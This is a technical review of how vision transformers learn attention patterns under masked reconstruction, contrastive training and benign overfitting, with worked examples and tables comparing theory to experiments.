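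This solution works because each feature belongs to a single cluster, but real photographs reuse features across clusters. If the same sky appeared in a mountain cluster where position 3 showed rock, position 3 would need a high correlation with sky in one cluster and a low one in the other, and a single entry of $Q$ can't provide both.

### How the correlations change

Let $A_m$ be the total attention that a masked patch $p$ gives to the visible patches of area $m$, and let $n$ be $p$'s area. Suppose all strengths are 1. A visible patch from area $n$ has usefulness $1 - A_n$, because it supplies the missing feature, and less of that feature is missing as $A_n$ grows. A visible patch from another area $m$ has usefulness $-A_m$, because it adds a feature that doesn't belong in the output. A masked patch has zero usefulness.

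Each feature's correlation with position $p$ changes in proportion to its share of attention times the gap between its usefulness and the average. Leaving out some terms that are small at the start, this gives the approximate update rules of Huang and colleagues. For the feature of the patch's own area, the rate is

$$A_n\,(1-A_n)^2$$

and for the global feature, when $p$ lies in a local area, it is

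$$-A_1\,\big(A_1(1-A_1) + A_n(1-A_n)\big)$$

The correlation with the patch's own feature therefore always rises, and a local patch's correlation with the global feature always falls. Both rates also include the factor $\gamma/K$, which accounts for how often $p$ is masked in an image from that cluster.

The target's rate is roughly proportional to its share of attention, $A_n$. The global feature's rate is roughly proportional to the square of its share, because attention to the global feature does more damage as that share grows.

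### The information gap

All patches get equal attention at the start, so the shares depend only on the sizes of the areas. In powers of $P$, $A_1$ is about $P^{-(1-\kappa_c)}$ and $A_n$ about $P^{-(1-\kappa_s)}$. The global feature's rate is then about $P^{-2(1-\kappa_c)}$, and dividing it by the target's rate gives $P^{\Delta}$, with

$$\Delta = (1-\kappa_s) - 2(1-\kappa_c)$$

Huang and colleagues call $\Delta$ the information gap. It is positive when the square of the global area's fraction of the image is larger than the local area's fraction. Their proofs cover three cases, all with gaps that stay clearly away from zero.

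| Information gap | Location of the masked patch | How its correlations develop |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Local area | The correlation with the global feature falls to a negative value of order $\log P$. Then the correlation with the patch's own feature rises until training converges. |
| Positive | Global area | The correlation with the global feature, which is also the patch's own, rises from the start. |
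| Negative | Any area | The correlation with the patch's own feature rises from the start. |

The switch in the first case happens because the global feature's rate shrinks along with its share. For strengths near $L$, the two rates are equal when the global correlation has fallen to about $-\frac{\Delta}{2L}\log P$. Once it falls slightly further, the global rate is much smaller than the target's, and the target's growth dominates from then on.

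### An example with 196 patches

An image of 196 patches might have a global area of 120, a local area of 8, and other small local areas that fill the rest. The exponents are then $\kappa_c = 0.907$ and $\kappa_s = 0.394$, so the information gap is 0.42.

With 75% of the patches masked, about 30 global patches and 2 patches of the local area stay visible. A masked patch in the local area starts by giving 30/196 = 0.153 of its attention to the global feature and 2/196 = 0.0102 to its own. The rules then give:

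- For the global feature: −0.153 × (0.153 × 0.847 + 0.0102 × 0.990) = −0.021.
- For the target feature: 0.0102 × 0.990² = +0.010.

The global correlation falls about twice as fast as the target correlation rises. If the target's share stayed at 0.0102, the rates would balance when the global share fell to about 0.10. The next table shows both correlations, computed in small steps, with all strengths equal to 1 and the same number of visible patches throughout. One unit of time is the number of steps in which a rate of 0.01 changes a correlation by 0.01.

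| Time | Correlation with global feature | Correlation with own feature | Attention to global feature | Attention to own feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.153 | 0.010 |
| 20 | −0.33 | 0.23 | 0.114 | 0.013 |
| 40 | −0.56 | 0.53 | 0.093 | 0.018 |
| 60 | −0.73 | 0.97 | 0.079 | 0.029 |
| 80 | −0.88 | 1.7 | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| 100 | −1.1 | 3.6 | 0.043 | 0.29 |
| 120 | −1.2 | 5.5 | 0.014 | 0.74 |

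The two rates become equal at about time 20. The global share is then 0.114 instead of 0.10, because the target's share has grown by then. The two phases overlap heavily at this image size because the global rate starts out only about twice the other rate. The theorem separates the phases cleanly only because $P^\Delta$ becomes very large as the number of patches grows.

The first phase also does little to bring about the second. The target correlation would grow at almost the same speed if the global correlation never changed. At the start, 75% of the attention goes to masked patches, so removing all attention from the global feature would raise the target's share only from 0.010 to 0.012. The phases come in this order because the global correlation changes faster at first.

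The model learns much sooner for a masked patch in the global area. The patch's correlation with its own feature starts growing at a rate of 0.153 × 0.847² = 0.110, eleven times the rate in the local area. Shrinking the global area to 24 patches changes the gap to −0.19. A local patch's correlation with the global feature then starts changing at a rate of only −0.0012, compared with +0.010 for its target, so the model effectively learns in one phase for that patch.

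The definition of the gap leaves out the masking ratio, which matters at this size. The target's rate is proportional to the fraction of patches that are visible, while the global feature's rate is roughly proportional to the square of that fraction. With 90% of the patches masked, both rates start at about 0.004, and the model no longer begins by ignoring the global feature, even though the gap is still 0.42.

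### Convergence, and the cost of small areas

Huang and colleagues prove that, for any sufficiently small learning rate $\eta$, the loss for each patch comes within $\epsilon$ of its minimum after at most

$$T = O\!\left(\frac{\log P}{\eta}\,P^{\,(1-\kappa_s)\max\{1,\;2(U/L-1)\}} + \frac{1}{\eta\,\epsilon}\log\frac{P}{\epsilon}\right)$$

steps. By then, a masked patch gives nearly all its attention to the visible patches of its own area, with $(1-A_n)^2$ at most of order $\epsilon$. This holds for positive and negative gaps. (Contrastive training on a noisy version of the same data instead makes every patch attend to the global area.)

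The minimum loss is not zero, because a mask sometimes hides a whole area. In the 196-patch example, a masked patch in the local area has seven neighbours in that area, and the mask has a 13% chance of hiding all seven. This chance shrinks exponentially as areas grow, so it is negligible in the limit that the theorem describes.

Small local areas lengthen the first part of training. The factor $P^{1-\kappa_s}$ is the number of patches in the image divided by the number in the local area. If the strengths vary little, with $U/L$ at most 1.5, halving the local area doubles the first term of the bound. If $U = 2L$, the term quadruples. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the training time, but the update rule also makes smaller areas start more slowly. A local area of 4 patches starts with a rate of 0.005 instead of 0.010.

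The second term describes the end of training, when halving the remaining error takes about twice as many steps. The same is true for the student that learns from a convolutional teacher.

### Should attention use position or content?

Attention could also focus on the right area through position-position correlations, as in Jelassi and colleagues' theory. In Huang and colleagues' model, these correlations stay close to zero because only one patch contributes to each. For positions in the same area, the position-position update is smaller than the feature-position update by a factor of about the number of patches in the area. In the 196-patch example, it is about an eighth as large for the local area and less than a hundredth as large for the global one.

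Huang and colleagues also argue that position-position correlations would misdirect attention, for two reasons:

- They don't distinguish visible patches from masked ones. Suppose a masked patch spread all its attention evenly over the eight positions of its area, of which two are visible. Only a quarter of the attention would reach patches with content, so the output would have a quarter of the right strength.
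- They are the same for every image, while the areas differ between clusters. If two positions both show sky in beach images but show different things in forest images, a high correlation between them helps in one cluster and harms in the other.

They conclude that theories based only on position can't fully explain how vision transformers attend to the right area when layouts vary. The conclusion is sound for layouts that vary in this way.

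The problem with masked patches is less general. It arises partly because the model fixes each patch's value to its content. A trainable value matrix could correct the strength on average by multiplying every output by four, but not for masks that leave more or fewer patches visible. Some decoders avoid the problem. *Rethinking Patch Dependence for Masked Autoencoders* (Fu, Lian and colleagues, 2024) introduces a decoder in which masked patches attend only to visible ones. It matched or outperformed the standard design on image classification and on outlining objects.

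The position-position correlations stay small only if there are also few clusters. Each feature-position correlation gets updates from only one cluster, while each position-position correlation gets them from every cluster. If $K$ clusters shared the same layout, the update rules would make the position-position update about $K/C$ times as large as the feature-position one, where $C$ is the number of patches in an area. With 100 clusters and areas of 8 patches, the position-position correlations would grow about twelve times as fast as the feature-position ones. Huang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the number of clusters grows much more slowly than the size of the areas.

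Real photographs fall between sharing one layout and having unrelated layouts. Large objects appear in different places from image to image, but neighbouring patches tend to look alike wherever they are, so attending to nearby positions helps in almost every image. The theory can't represent this regularity, because it allows an area to consist of patches scattered over the grid.

Trained decoders use both position and content. Yue and colleagues applied the same mask to many ImageNet images and compared the masked patches' attention maps across images. In the first decoder layer, the maps were nearly the same for every image, with an average similarity of up to 0.9. From the third layer on, they were much less alike, and attention moved towards related content. The first decoder layer is the closest match to the theory's single layer, because its masked queries contain only position. Feature-position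 correlations would make this layer's attention vary with the image, so the result counts against the theory's claim that these correlations dominate.

Yue and colleagues then replaced the decoder's attention with a fixed average over nearby patches, weighted by distance. After pretraining with this decoder, the encoder reached 82.5% accuracy with fine-tuning, compared with 82.9% with the ordinary decoder. Using a single convolution layer as the decoder also gave 82.9%. A decoder that attends by position alone is therefore enough to train a useful encoder. But the encoder still had full attention, so the experiment doesn't show that position-only attention is enough for the whole network.

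### Do masked patches attend to visible ones?

The theory's other prediction, that masked patches learn to attend to visible ones, has better support. In a trained masked autoencoder, Fu and colleagues measured an average attention value of 1.42 from masked to visible patches and 0.39 between masked patches.

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2025) seem to find the opposite in *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoder*. They tracked how much the decoder relies on visible and masked patches by adding up attention over all its layers. After about 50 passes through the training data, it relied more on the masked patches.

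The two findings are compatible because a placeholder is empty only when it enters the decoder. After one layer, it contains information from the visible patches, which later layers can use. In the one-layer theory, a masked patch always contributes zero, so attending to it doesn't help. Still, Fu and colleagues' decoder works well without any attention between masked patches, which suggests that decoders don't need to pass information through them.

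### How patch size and masking ratio set the range

The areas in Huang and colleagues' theory have no spatial extent, so the theory can't predict the distance over which a network gathers information. *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (Bisulco, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question with a linear masked autoencoder that has no attention. An encoder matrix $A$ compresses the image to $k$ numbers, and a decoder matrix $B$ expands them again. Masking hides each patch with probability $m$. The loss includes both visible and hidden pixels.

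If the rows of $X$ are the images, averaging over masks turns the loss into

$$\|X - (1-m)XAB\|^2 + m(1-m)\,\|GAB\|^2$$

where $G^\top G$ is the matrix of pixel correlations $X^\top X$ with all correlations between different patches set to zero. The first term rewards reconstruction. The second penalises reliance on pixels within a patch, because masking hides them all together. A larger patch size brings more of the correlations under this penalty.

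Bisulco and colleagues solve this problem exactly. With $V = (1-m)X^\top X + m\,G^\top G$, the best decoder uses the top $k$ eigenvectors of

$$X^\top X\, V^{-1} X^\top X$$

Without masking, $V$ equals $X^\top X$ and the solution is PCA. The same happens if pixels are correlated only within patches, because then no patch helps predict another.

The smallest possible case shows the effect of the masking ratio. Take two patches of one pixel each, with variance 1 and correlation $c$, and no compression. The solution reconstructs each pixel from both, and the weight on the other pixel relative to the pixel itself is

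$$\frac{m\,c}{1-(1-m)\,c^2}$$

For $c = 0.9$, this ratio rises from 0 without masking to 0.76 at 50% masking and 0.86 at 80%, so the network relies more on a pixel's neighbour when that pixel is hidden more often.

In a larger example, Bisulco and colleagues used 32 values on a ring, each +1 or −1, with correlations that decrease with distance. They compressed these to six numbers, using patches of eight values and 50% masking. The ordinary autoencoder learned smooth waves across the whole ring. The masked autoencoder gave most weight to the values at the edges of each patch, which are the best predictors of the next patch.

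Experiments with linear models trained on CIFAR-10 measured how strongly each input pixel affects each output pixel. The ordinary autoencoder relied mostly on nearby pixels, and adding random noise to its inputs widened this range only slightly. Masking widened it much more, and the range grew with both the masking ratio and the patch size.

A longer range helps on tasks that need distant information. Bisulco and colleagues used the learned features to predict the responses of striped filters of various widths. Higher masking ratios improved predictions for wide filters but made little difference for narrow ones. On small images of street scenes, masked training also gave better depth estimates than ordinary reconstruction when the network compressed the image to few numbers.

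In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 with 60% masking, larger patches made each predicted pixel depend on a wider region of the image, while changing the masking ratio made much less difference. Yue and colleagues, by contrast, found that raising the ratio from 30% to 90% on ImageNet clearly increased the average distance over which patches attend, especially in deeper layers. The studies used different datasets and patch sizes, and only the second measured attention distance. The results can both be right, because patches can attend over long distances without changing the output much.

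A longer range does not by itself improve the pretrained network. On CIFAR-10, Bisulco and colleagues found that the masking ratio had no consistent effect on classification accuracy. The best ratio fell as the patches got larger, and small patches with heavy masking gave the best results. Low reconstruction error also predicted classification accuracy poorly.

### Nearby patches first

The linear model uses the same weights for every image, while a transformer adapts them to each image. In one CIFAR-10 example from Bisulco and colleagues, the network's prediction for part of a horse also depended on the shirt of the person beside it. The network used similar background elsewhere in the image to predict background pixels. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' prediction that attention follows content when the layout varies.

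Trained transformers seem to learn in a different order from the one in theory. In Huang and colleagues' theoretical model, a masked patch first attends equally to the whole image and ends up attending to its own area. In the transformers that Bisulco and colleagues studied, each predicted pixel at first depended on a small region around it, and this region widened during training.

A likely explanation is that the correlation between pixels in real images falls with distance, as it did in all five datasets that Bisulco and colleagues examined. If strong correlations are learned first, as the results on PCA suggest, a network should learn to use nearby patches before distant ones. In the theory, all patches within an area are equally correlated, so the data don't favour the nearest ones. The comparison isn't exact, because the theory tracks attention weights, while the experiment tracked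 how inputs affect outputs, which also depends on the other layers.

Large networks do begin to group patches by content early in training. Shin and colleagues split the patches of each ImageNet image into two groups, based on the similarity of the network's representations of them, and followed these groups over 400 passes through the data. From very early in training, patches were clearly more similar within groups than between them, and the difference tended to grow. The relations between patches changed most in the early passes and then gradually settled. A split into two groups is too coarse to test whether patches in small areas first learn to ignore the global feature.

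## Why does contrastive training settle on the most widespread feature?

Contrastive training also works without labels, but it compares whole images instead of predicting hidden patches. It first alters each image in two random ways, such as by cropping it or changing its colours. The network turns each altered version, called a view, into a single vector. Training makes the vectors of two views of the same image similar and the vectors of different images dissimilar. Huang and colleagues prove that in their one-layer model, contrastive training leads every patch to attend to the image's global feature, including patches in local areas.

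### One vector per image

The images have the same clusters and areas as in the masked-reconstruction theory, except that every patch now also contains random noise about as long as a feature vector. Each view hides a random part of the patches by setting them to zero, which stands in for cropping. The attention weight from position $p$ to patch $q$ depends on $p$'s position and $q$'s content, and the output averages over all $P$ positions:

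$$a_{p\to q} = \frac{e^{\,e_p^\top Q X_q}}{\sum_r e^{\,e_p^\top Q X_r}}, \qquad F(X) = \frac1P \sum_p \sum_q a_{p\to q}\, X_q$$

The similarity $S(X, X')$ of two images is the dot product of $F(X)$ and $F(X')$. For two views $X^+$ and $X^{++}$ of one image, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[-\tau \log \frac{e^{S(X^+,X^{++})/\tau}}{\sum_{X'} e^{S(X^+,X')/\tau}}\right] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|Q\|^2$$

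The sum in the denominator covers $X^{++}$ and a batch of unmasked comparison images. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity, and the last term penalises large entries in $Q$. The gradient passes only through $F(X^+)$ because training treats the other vector in each dot product as a constant (a stopped gradient). As before, $Q$ starts at zero.

### Agreement needs only one shared feature

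Let $A_i$ be the share of attention that the visible patches of area $i$ receive, averaged over all positions. If every feature has strength 1 and we leave out the noise, the similarity of the two views is

$$S(X^+, X^{++}) = \sum_i A_i(X^+)\, A_i(X^{++})$$

The shares add up to at most 1, so the similarity is highest when all positions attend to the same area. In the earlier image of 196 patches, with a global area of 120 and a local area of 8, the similarity is 1 if all positions attend to one area, but only about 0.39 if each position attends to its own area, as masked reconstruction trains it to.

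Images from different clusters share no features, so their similarity is zero whichever area the network uses. A local area would therefore work almost as well as the global one, but masking sometimes hides all of it. With 75% of the patches hidden, at least one of the two views is missing all eight local patches in about 18% of pairs.

The starting point favours the global area much more strongly. At $Q = 0$ attention is uniform, so the largest area gets the most. Suppose that all comparison images come from other clusters. A patch is then useful to the extent that the other view's vector contains its feature, which is again the share $A_m$. The formula for the update of one logit gives the initial rate of change of any position's correlation with feature $m$, up to a common factor:

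$$A_m\Big(A_m - \sum_i A_i^2\Big)$$

The table shows the initial rates for a position in the local area under both kinds of training, with 75% of the patches hidden.

| Correlation of the local position | Masked reconstruction | Contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| With the global feature | −0.021 | +0.020 |
| With its own area's feature | +0.010 | −0.0001 |

(Each column leaves out a different constant factor, so only the signs and the ratios within a column are meaningful.)

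Contrastive training has no separate target for each position, unlike masked training, where the global feature is the wrong content for a local position. Attending to the global feature from any position makes the two views agree, so its correlation rises at every position. As it rises, both views contain more of the global feature, which makes attending to it even more useful.

A smaller imbalance has the same effect. When the global area has only 24 patches, the global correlation still grows about 12 times as fast as a local one in contrastive training, while masked training effectively starts with each position's own feature.

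### What the theorem proves

Huang and colleagues prove that, after a number of steps polynomial in $P$, the loss is very close to its minimum. With high probability, nearly all of every position's attention then goes to the visible patches of the global area. The correlations with global features reach the order of $\log P$, while those with local features stay close to zero. The theorem holds whether the information gap is positive or negative, provided it isn't close to zero. The global area must be larger than the local ones by at least a small power of $P$, so "mild imbalance" doesn't include areas of equal size.

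The trained network gives nearly the same vector to every image in a cluster. Its vectors separate beaches from forests but don't reliably separate one beach from another. In this theory, separating the clusters is enough to bring the loss close to its minimum.

The early part of the argument needs enough clusters, a condition the theorem does not state. The views are masked but the comparison images are not, so with 75% masking, a comparison image from the same cluster shows four times as much of the global feature as the other view does. If the loss weights all comparison images about equally at the start, this multiplies the rates in the example by $1 - 4/K$, where $K$ is the number of clusters. With fewer than four clusters, the global correlation would fall at first. The proof is also only a sketch, and it uses a smaller weight penalty for the early stage than for convergence.

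By the same formula, a feature gains attention only if it is more common in the image than in the comparison images. In the theory, each feature belongs to a single cluster, so the feature that covers most of an image also distinguishes it from images in other clusters. But in photographs, blue sky may cover most of an image and also appear in many of the comparison images. Their vectors then contain sky too, which cancels the benefit of attending to it. Because the theory doesn't separate how much of an image a feature covers from how well it distinguishes that image, it can't predict which matters more in real images.

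### Is the loss responsible for the difference?

Besides using a different loss from the masked theorem, the contrastive theorem adds noise, a weight penalty and a stopped gradient. Its model also builds queries from position alone and keys from content alone, and averages all positions into one vector.

Several of these differences probably matter little. The queries of masked patches also contain only position. Keys without positions rule out position-position correlations, but those stay close to zero in the masked theory. The weight penalty shrinks every entry of $Q$ by the same proportion, so it doesn't favour the global feature, although it helps keep weak correlations small. The stopped gradient removes one of the two paths by which $Q$ affects the agreement between views. Since the two views play the same role, restoring that path should mostly strengthen the pull towards agreement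 without changing its direction.

Averaging the positions matters much more, because the loss then doesn't reward different positions for attending to different areas. A contrastive loss that compared individual patches would give each position its own target, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. The result is therefore best read as applying to losses that compare one vector per image. Training the same network on the same noisy images with each loss in turn would be a cleaner test.

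The collapse also depends on how little of the model is trainable. In *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a transformer with a layer of $m$ neurons after the attention, trained on data whose $d$ features occur with different frequencies. The neurons' weights grow faster in the directions of frequent features, and rare features end up weaker but still present. Imbalance reduces the number of neurons that the theorem guarantees will specialise in a single feature. If the rarest feature is half as common as the most common one, the guarantee falls from about $m/d$ to $m/d^4$. Frequency here means how often a feature occurs across the data, not how much of one image it covers, so the result doesn't test the collapse onto a global area. But it suggests that a network with more trainable parts can prefer common features without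 losing the others.

### Shared attention maps in trained networks

An observation about real networks prompted the theorem. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared two 12-layer vision transformers trained on ImageNet, one with the contrastive method MoCo v3 and one with the masked method SimMIM. In the later layers of the contrastive network, patches in different parts of an image had almost identical attention maps, which followed the shape of the main object. In the masked network, patches attended mainly to nearby and similar patches.

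Park and colleagues measured this with normalised mutual information, which here measures how much the attention map varies from patch to patch. It is 0 if all patches have the same map and 1 if each patch attends to a single patch that no other patch attends to. In the later layers it was much lower for MoCo v3, the contrastive network, than for SimMIM, the masked one. DINO, which also matches whole-image outputs, resembled MoCo v3, while the masked methods BEiT and MAE (the masked autoencoder) resembled SimMIM.

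Because of the shared maps, attention in the contrastive network shifted all patches of an image by nearly the same amount, which moved different images apart without separating the patches within an image. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that contrastive networks did better when a linear classifier used their frozen features, while masked networks did better at object detection and, for large models, after fine-tuning.

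They also found that patches in the contrastive network attended over longer distances. Attention distance is the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by attention. Huang and colleagues point out that a large value doesn't prove a collapse. If patches on the left attend to the far right and vice versa, the distances are long but the targets differ.

Their alternative, the attention diversity metric, compares the targets directly:

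1. For each patch, find the ten patches to which it gives the most attention.
2. Write their row and column coordinates one after another as a vector of 20 numbers.
3. Average the distance between these vectors over all pairs of patches.

If every patch has the same ten targets in the same order, the metric is zero, however far away those targets are. (The same targets in a different order can give a positive value, so the metric may slightly overstate diversity.)

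Huang and colleagues measured attention diversity across the 12 heads in the last layer of four trained ViT-B/16 networks, using 152 images. MAE had clearly more diverse attention than MoCo v3, DINO and DeiT. DeiT learns from labels and never compares views, so a shared attention pattern isn't specific to contrastive training. All three networks with low diversity learn from a loss on the whole image, which fits the explanation that averaging, or another form of image-level output, removes the need for different attention targets.

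The comparison with MAE doesn't match the masked theorem closely. The theorem describes how masked patches attend to visible ones, which happens in MAE's decoder, but the metric uses the encoder. SimMIM, which has only a shallow prediction layer after its main network, is a closer match.

These measurements also describe finished networks, so they can't show that the global correlation grew first. Shin and colleagues followed MoCo during training and found that the relations between its patches gradually stabilized, with some instability in certain layers, but they didn't track how much attention particular features received. The attention maps also don't establish that the chosen feature is the most widespread one. An object's shape may well be what distinguishes an image, but the background often covers more patches.

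### Which views produce useful patch features?

A study of DINO tests more directly what a network learns from agreement between views. DINO trains a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher", whose weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. Both summarise the image with a class token, an extra token that doesn't correspond to any patch. DINO has no comparison images, so the contrastive theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but it also rewards agreement between views of the same image.

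In *Two Global Crops Suffice*, Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026) trained 24-layer vision transformers on ImageNet with different sets of views. A global crop covers at least 32% of the image by default, and a local crop covers less. Some runs added the iBOT loss, which trains the student to predict the teacher's outputs for patches hidden from the student. The table gives nearest-neighbour classification accuracy and the percentage of labelled points on an object that the patch features correctly match to another object of the same category.

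| Training | Classification (%) | Points matched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two global crops | 72.4 | 31.2 |
| Two global and eight local crops | 79.1 | 32.0 |
| Two global and eight local crops, plus iBOT | 80.4 | 42.5 |
| One global and eight local crops | 47.0 | 10.6 |
| One global crop with four different colour changes | 22.4 | 20.1 |
| Global crops from two images of the same class | 31.0 | 7.3 |
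| iBOT alone | 1.8 | 6.8 |

Without iBOT, DINO reaches nearly all of its matching ability with just two global crops. Local crops improve classification but hardly change matching. This supports part of the theoretical account, because agreement between summaries of two large views is enough to organise what a network learns.

Other results are harder to reconcile with the theory. Its network eventually gives every position the same output, which would make it impossible to match one point on an object to another. In a real transformer, however, each attention layer adds its output to each patch's existing vector. If late attention shifts all patches by about the same amount, as Park and colleagues observed, the local differences built up in earlier layers can survive even when late attention maps collapse.

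The theory also can't explain why the choice of views matters so much. In the theoretical model, attention settles on the global area even if the two views are identical. Two images from the same cluster should also work about as well as two views of one image, because they share a global feature. In the experiment, removing the shift between crops reduced matching from 31.2% to 20.1%, and using different images of the same class reduced it to 7.3%. The theorem concerns attention, while the experiment measured features, so the outcomes aren't the same. But something about seeing the same object in overlapping crops is important for the features, and the theoretical model doesn't include it.

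Crop size also matters. When Sunagad and colleagues gave both global crops the same fixed size, classification was best with crops that covered 40% of the image, and point matching was best at 60%. Good image-level classification therefore doesn't reliably indicate good patch features.

In the theory of masked reconstruction, the targets are the hidden pixels. In iBOT, they are the outputs of a teacher that is still learning, so without the image-level loss nothing ties them to useful content. iBOT's failure without that loss therefore doesn't contradict the theory.

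### Losses that combine both aims

Park and colleagues trained networks on a weighted sum of the contrastive and masked losses. With suitable weights, the combination beat either loss alone, both with frozen features and with fine-tuning. When the contrastive loss had a weight of 20%, attention depended on the patch in the early layers and collapsed in the late layers. A network can thus learn both kinds of attention in different layers, which the one-layer theory cannot represent.

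Large vision models now often combine losses. *Sapiens2* (2026) combines masked reconstruction of pixels with a contrastive loss on the class token. DINOv2 and its successor combine the DINO and iBOT losses, as does *HERO* (2026), a model for microscope images of tissue.

The two aims still conflict at scale. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) report in *DINOv3* that patch features peak early and then get worse in long training runs with models of more than about 300 million parameters. They attribute this to a conflict between image-level understanding and detailed patch features. Their remedy, Gram anchoring, keeps the similarities between an image's patches close to those in an earlier version of the network. *HERO* also uses Gram anchoring, in a final stage of 20,000 steps.

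Adding a patch-level loss doesn't guarantee better local information either. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained DINO with and without iBOT at four model sizes. iBOT improved classification, object detection and segmentation (labelling each pixel by category) at every size. In the two smaller models, it made patches harder to match between views of the same image. In the two larger ones, matching was as good or better, but a linear model could recover less of the original colour and texture from the last layer.

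iBOT's masked loss uses learned features as targets, so the network can reach a low loss while discarding details that a pixel loss would force it to keep. Weng and colleagues also tested Gram anchoring with an anchor network trained without iBOT. This substantially improved patch matching in a 12-layer model. In a 24-layer model, it made more colour and texture recoverable from the deep layers but didn't consistently improve matching.

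## When does training fit noise instead of signal, and how does the optimiser matter?

A network can fit its training images by learning the feature that determines the label or by memorising the random noise in each image. Either brings the training loss close to zero, but only the feature helps on new images. Every image that contains the feature helps the network learn it, whereas a particular piece of noise occurs in just one image. The outcome therefore depends on the number of images, the strength of the feature, and how the optimiser turns gradients into steps.

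### A model that can memorise

Jiang and colleagues train a small vision transformer on $N$ images of $P$ patches each. One patch in each image is the signal, $\mu_+$ if the label is +1 and $\mu_-$ if it is −1. The two signal vectors are orthogonal and have the same length $\|\mu\|$. The other patches contain independent Gaussian noise that is orthogonal to both signals. One of these noise patches is much stronger than the rest, with a standard deviation of $5\sqrt{P}\,\sigma$ per coordinate instead of $\sigma$.

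There are no position vectors, so only content affects the logits. The prediction averages over all positions:

$$F(X) = \frac1P \sum_p \sum_q a_{p\to q}\, V(X_q), \qquad V(x) = w_O^\top W_V\, x$$

The value score $V(x)$ is how much a patch pushes the prediction towards +1. Gradient descent trains the query, key and value matrices together from small random values, while the output vector $w_O$ stays fixed.

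Each logit is a feature-feature correlation between a query patch and a key patch, either of which can be signal or noise. Two differences between logits describe the attention pattern in an image:

- The signal-signal logit minus the signal-noise logit gives the signal patch's preference for itself over a noise patch.
- The noise-signal logit minus the noise-noise logit gives a noise patch's preference for the signal.

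If both are large, every position attends to the signal. If both are very negative, every position attends to noise.

The signal-to-noise ratio is $\mathrm{SNR} = \|\mu\|/(\sigma\sqrt d)$, where $d$ is the patch dimension. It compares the length of the signal with the typical length of an ordinary noise patch. Benign overfitting means that the network fits its training data perfectly and still predicts well on new data. (In this model every label is correct, so the signal alone is enough to fit the training set. In other work on benign overfitting, the network also has to fit wrong labels.)

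### Why more images favour the signal

At the start, attention is nearly uniform and all predictions are close to zero. About half of the images contain $\mu_+$, and each of them pushes $V(\mu_+)$ upwards. A noise patch $\xi$ gets a push only from its own image, provided that $d$ is large enough for noise patches to be nearly orthogonal to each other. Leaving out common factors, one step of gradient descent changes the two scores by

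$$\Delta V(\mu_+) \propto \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{2}, \qquad |\Delta V(\xi)| \propto \frac{\|\xi\|^2}{N}$$

For an ordinary noise patch, the ratio of the two is $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2/2$. Jiang and colleagues prove that gradient descent brings the training loss down to any small target $\epsilon$, whether the signal is strong or weak. The test loss is then close to zero if $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is above a certain constant, but stays above a fixed positive level if $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is below another constant.

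If we ignore those constants, a network trained on 20 images with an SNR of 0.5 has $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2 = 5$, and the overfitting is benign. With an SNR of 0.1, the value is 0.2 and the overfitting is harmful. The network would need about 100 images to reach the threshold at that SNR, and halving the SNR quadruples the number required.

Jiang and colleagues point out that a similar theorem for convolutional networks requires more images when the SNR is below 1. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because the convolutional network applies a power of ReLU to each patch, whereas the transformer's value scores enter linearly. The calculation above also gives the same threshold with uniform attention.

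### Values first, then attention, then the loss

On the benign side, training goes through three stages.

1. The value scores separate. The signal's score grows until it is at least $3P$ times as large as that of any training noise patch. Random starting weights don't guarantee this advantage, and attention can't reliably move towards the signal without it.
2. Attention moves to the signal. The signal patch is now more useful than the average patch, so its logits rise. The proof gives a lower bound on the ratio between the signal's attention weight and a noise patch's, and this bound grows roughly as the square of the number of steps.
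3. The loss falls. Nearly all attention is already on the signal, but the predictions are still close to zero, and the loss is close to its starting value of 0.69. The signal's value score now grows logarithmically, and reaching a training loss of $\epsilon$ takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon$.

The feedback between values and attention thus favours the signal, whereas on the harmful side it favours the strong noise patch.

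The attention pattern carries over only partly to new images. During training, the noise patches of each image learn to attend to the signal, but the noise in a new image was not in the training data, and its logits for the signal average zero. Suppose an image has 16 patches, the signal patch attends only to itself, and the other 15 spread their attention evenly. The signal then gets about 12% of the attention on average, compared with nearly all of it in a training image. The prediction still has the right sign because the value scores of new noise are small. Good predictions on new images therefore depend more on what the value matrix has learned than on sharp attention.

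With 20 images, an SNR of 1 and a target loss of 0.01, the proof requires queries and keys with about 4 million dimensions and patches with about $1.6\times10^{13}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. A patch in a standard vision transformer has 768 dimensions, so evidence about networks of ordinary size has to come from experiments.

### Where the boundary lies in experiments

In their main simulation, Jiang and colleagues used 16 patches of 1,024 dimensions, between 2 and 20 training images, and SNRs from 0.16 to 15.6. They trained each network to a loss of 0.01. The boundary where test loss crossed 0.2 closely followed the curve $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2 = 1000$.

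A constant of 1,000 seems to conflict with a threshold of order one, and it would put both of the 20-image examples above on the harmful side. The constant is large mostly because the SNR is defined using the ordinary noise patches. The strong noise patch was 20 times as long as those, so its value score initially grew 400 times as fast. The signal's score initially grows $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2/800$ times as fast as the strong patch's. This ratio is 1.25 on the fitted curve, so the boundary lies close to where the two scores initially grow at the same rate.

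Two further runs, with four patches of 2,048 dimensions, fit the same explanation.

| | Benign run | Harmful run |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 16 | 10 |
| Length of the signal | 25 | 15 |
| $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ | 1,950 | 440 |
| Initial growth of signal score relative to strongest noise | 2.4 | 0.55 |
| Patch that gains attention | Signal | Strong noise patch |

The simulation is a weaker test of the exponent because, within the tested range, the fitted curve spans only about 4 to 20 images and SNRs of 7 to 16. Curves with a somewhat different exponent might fit about as well.

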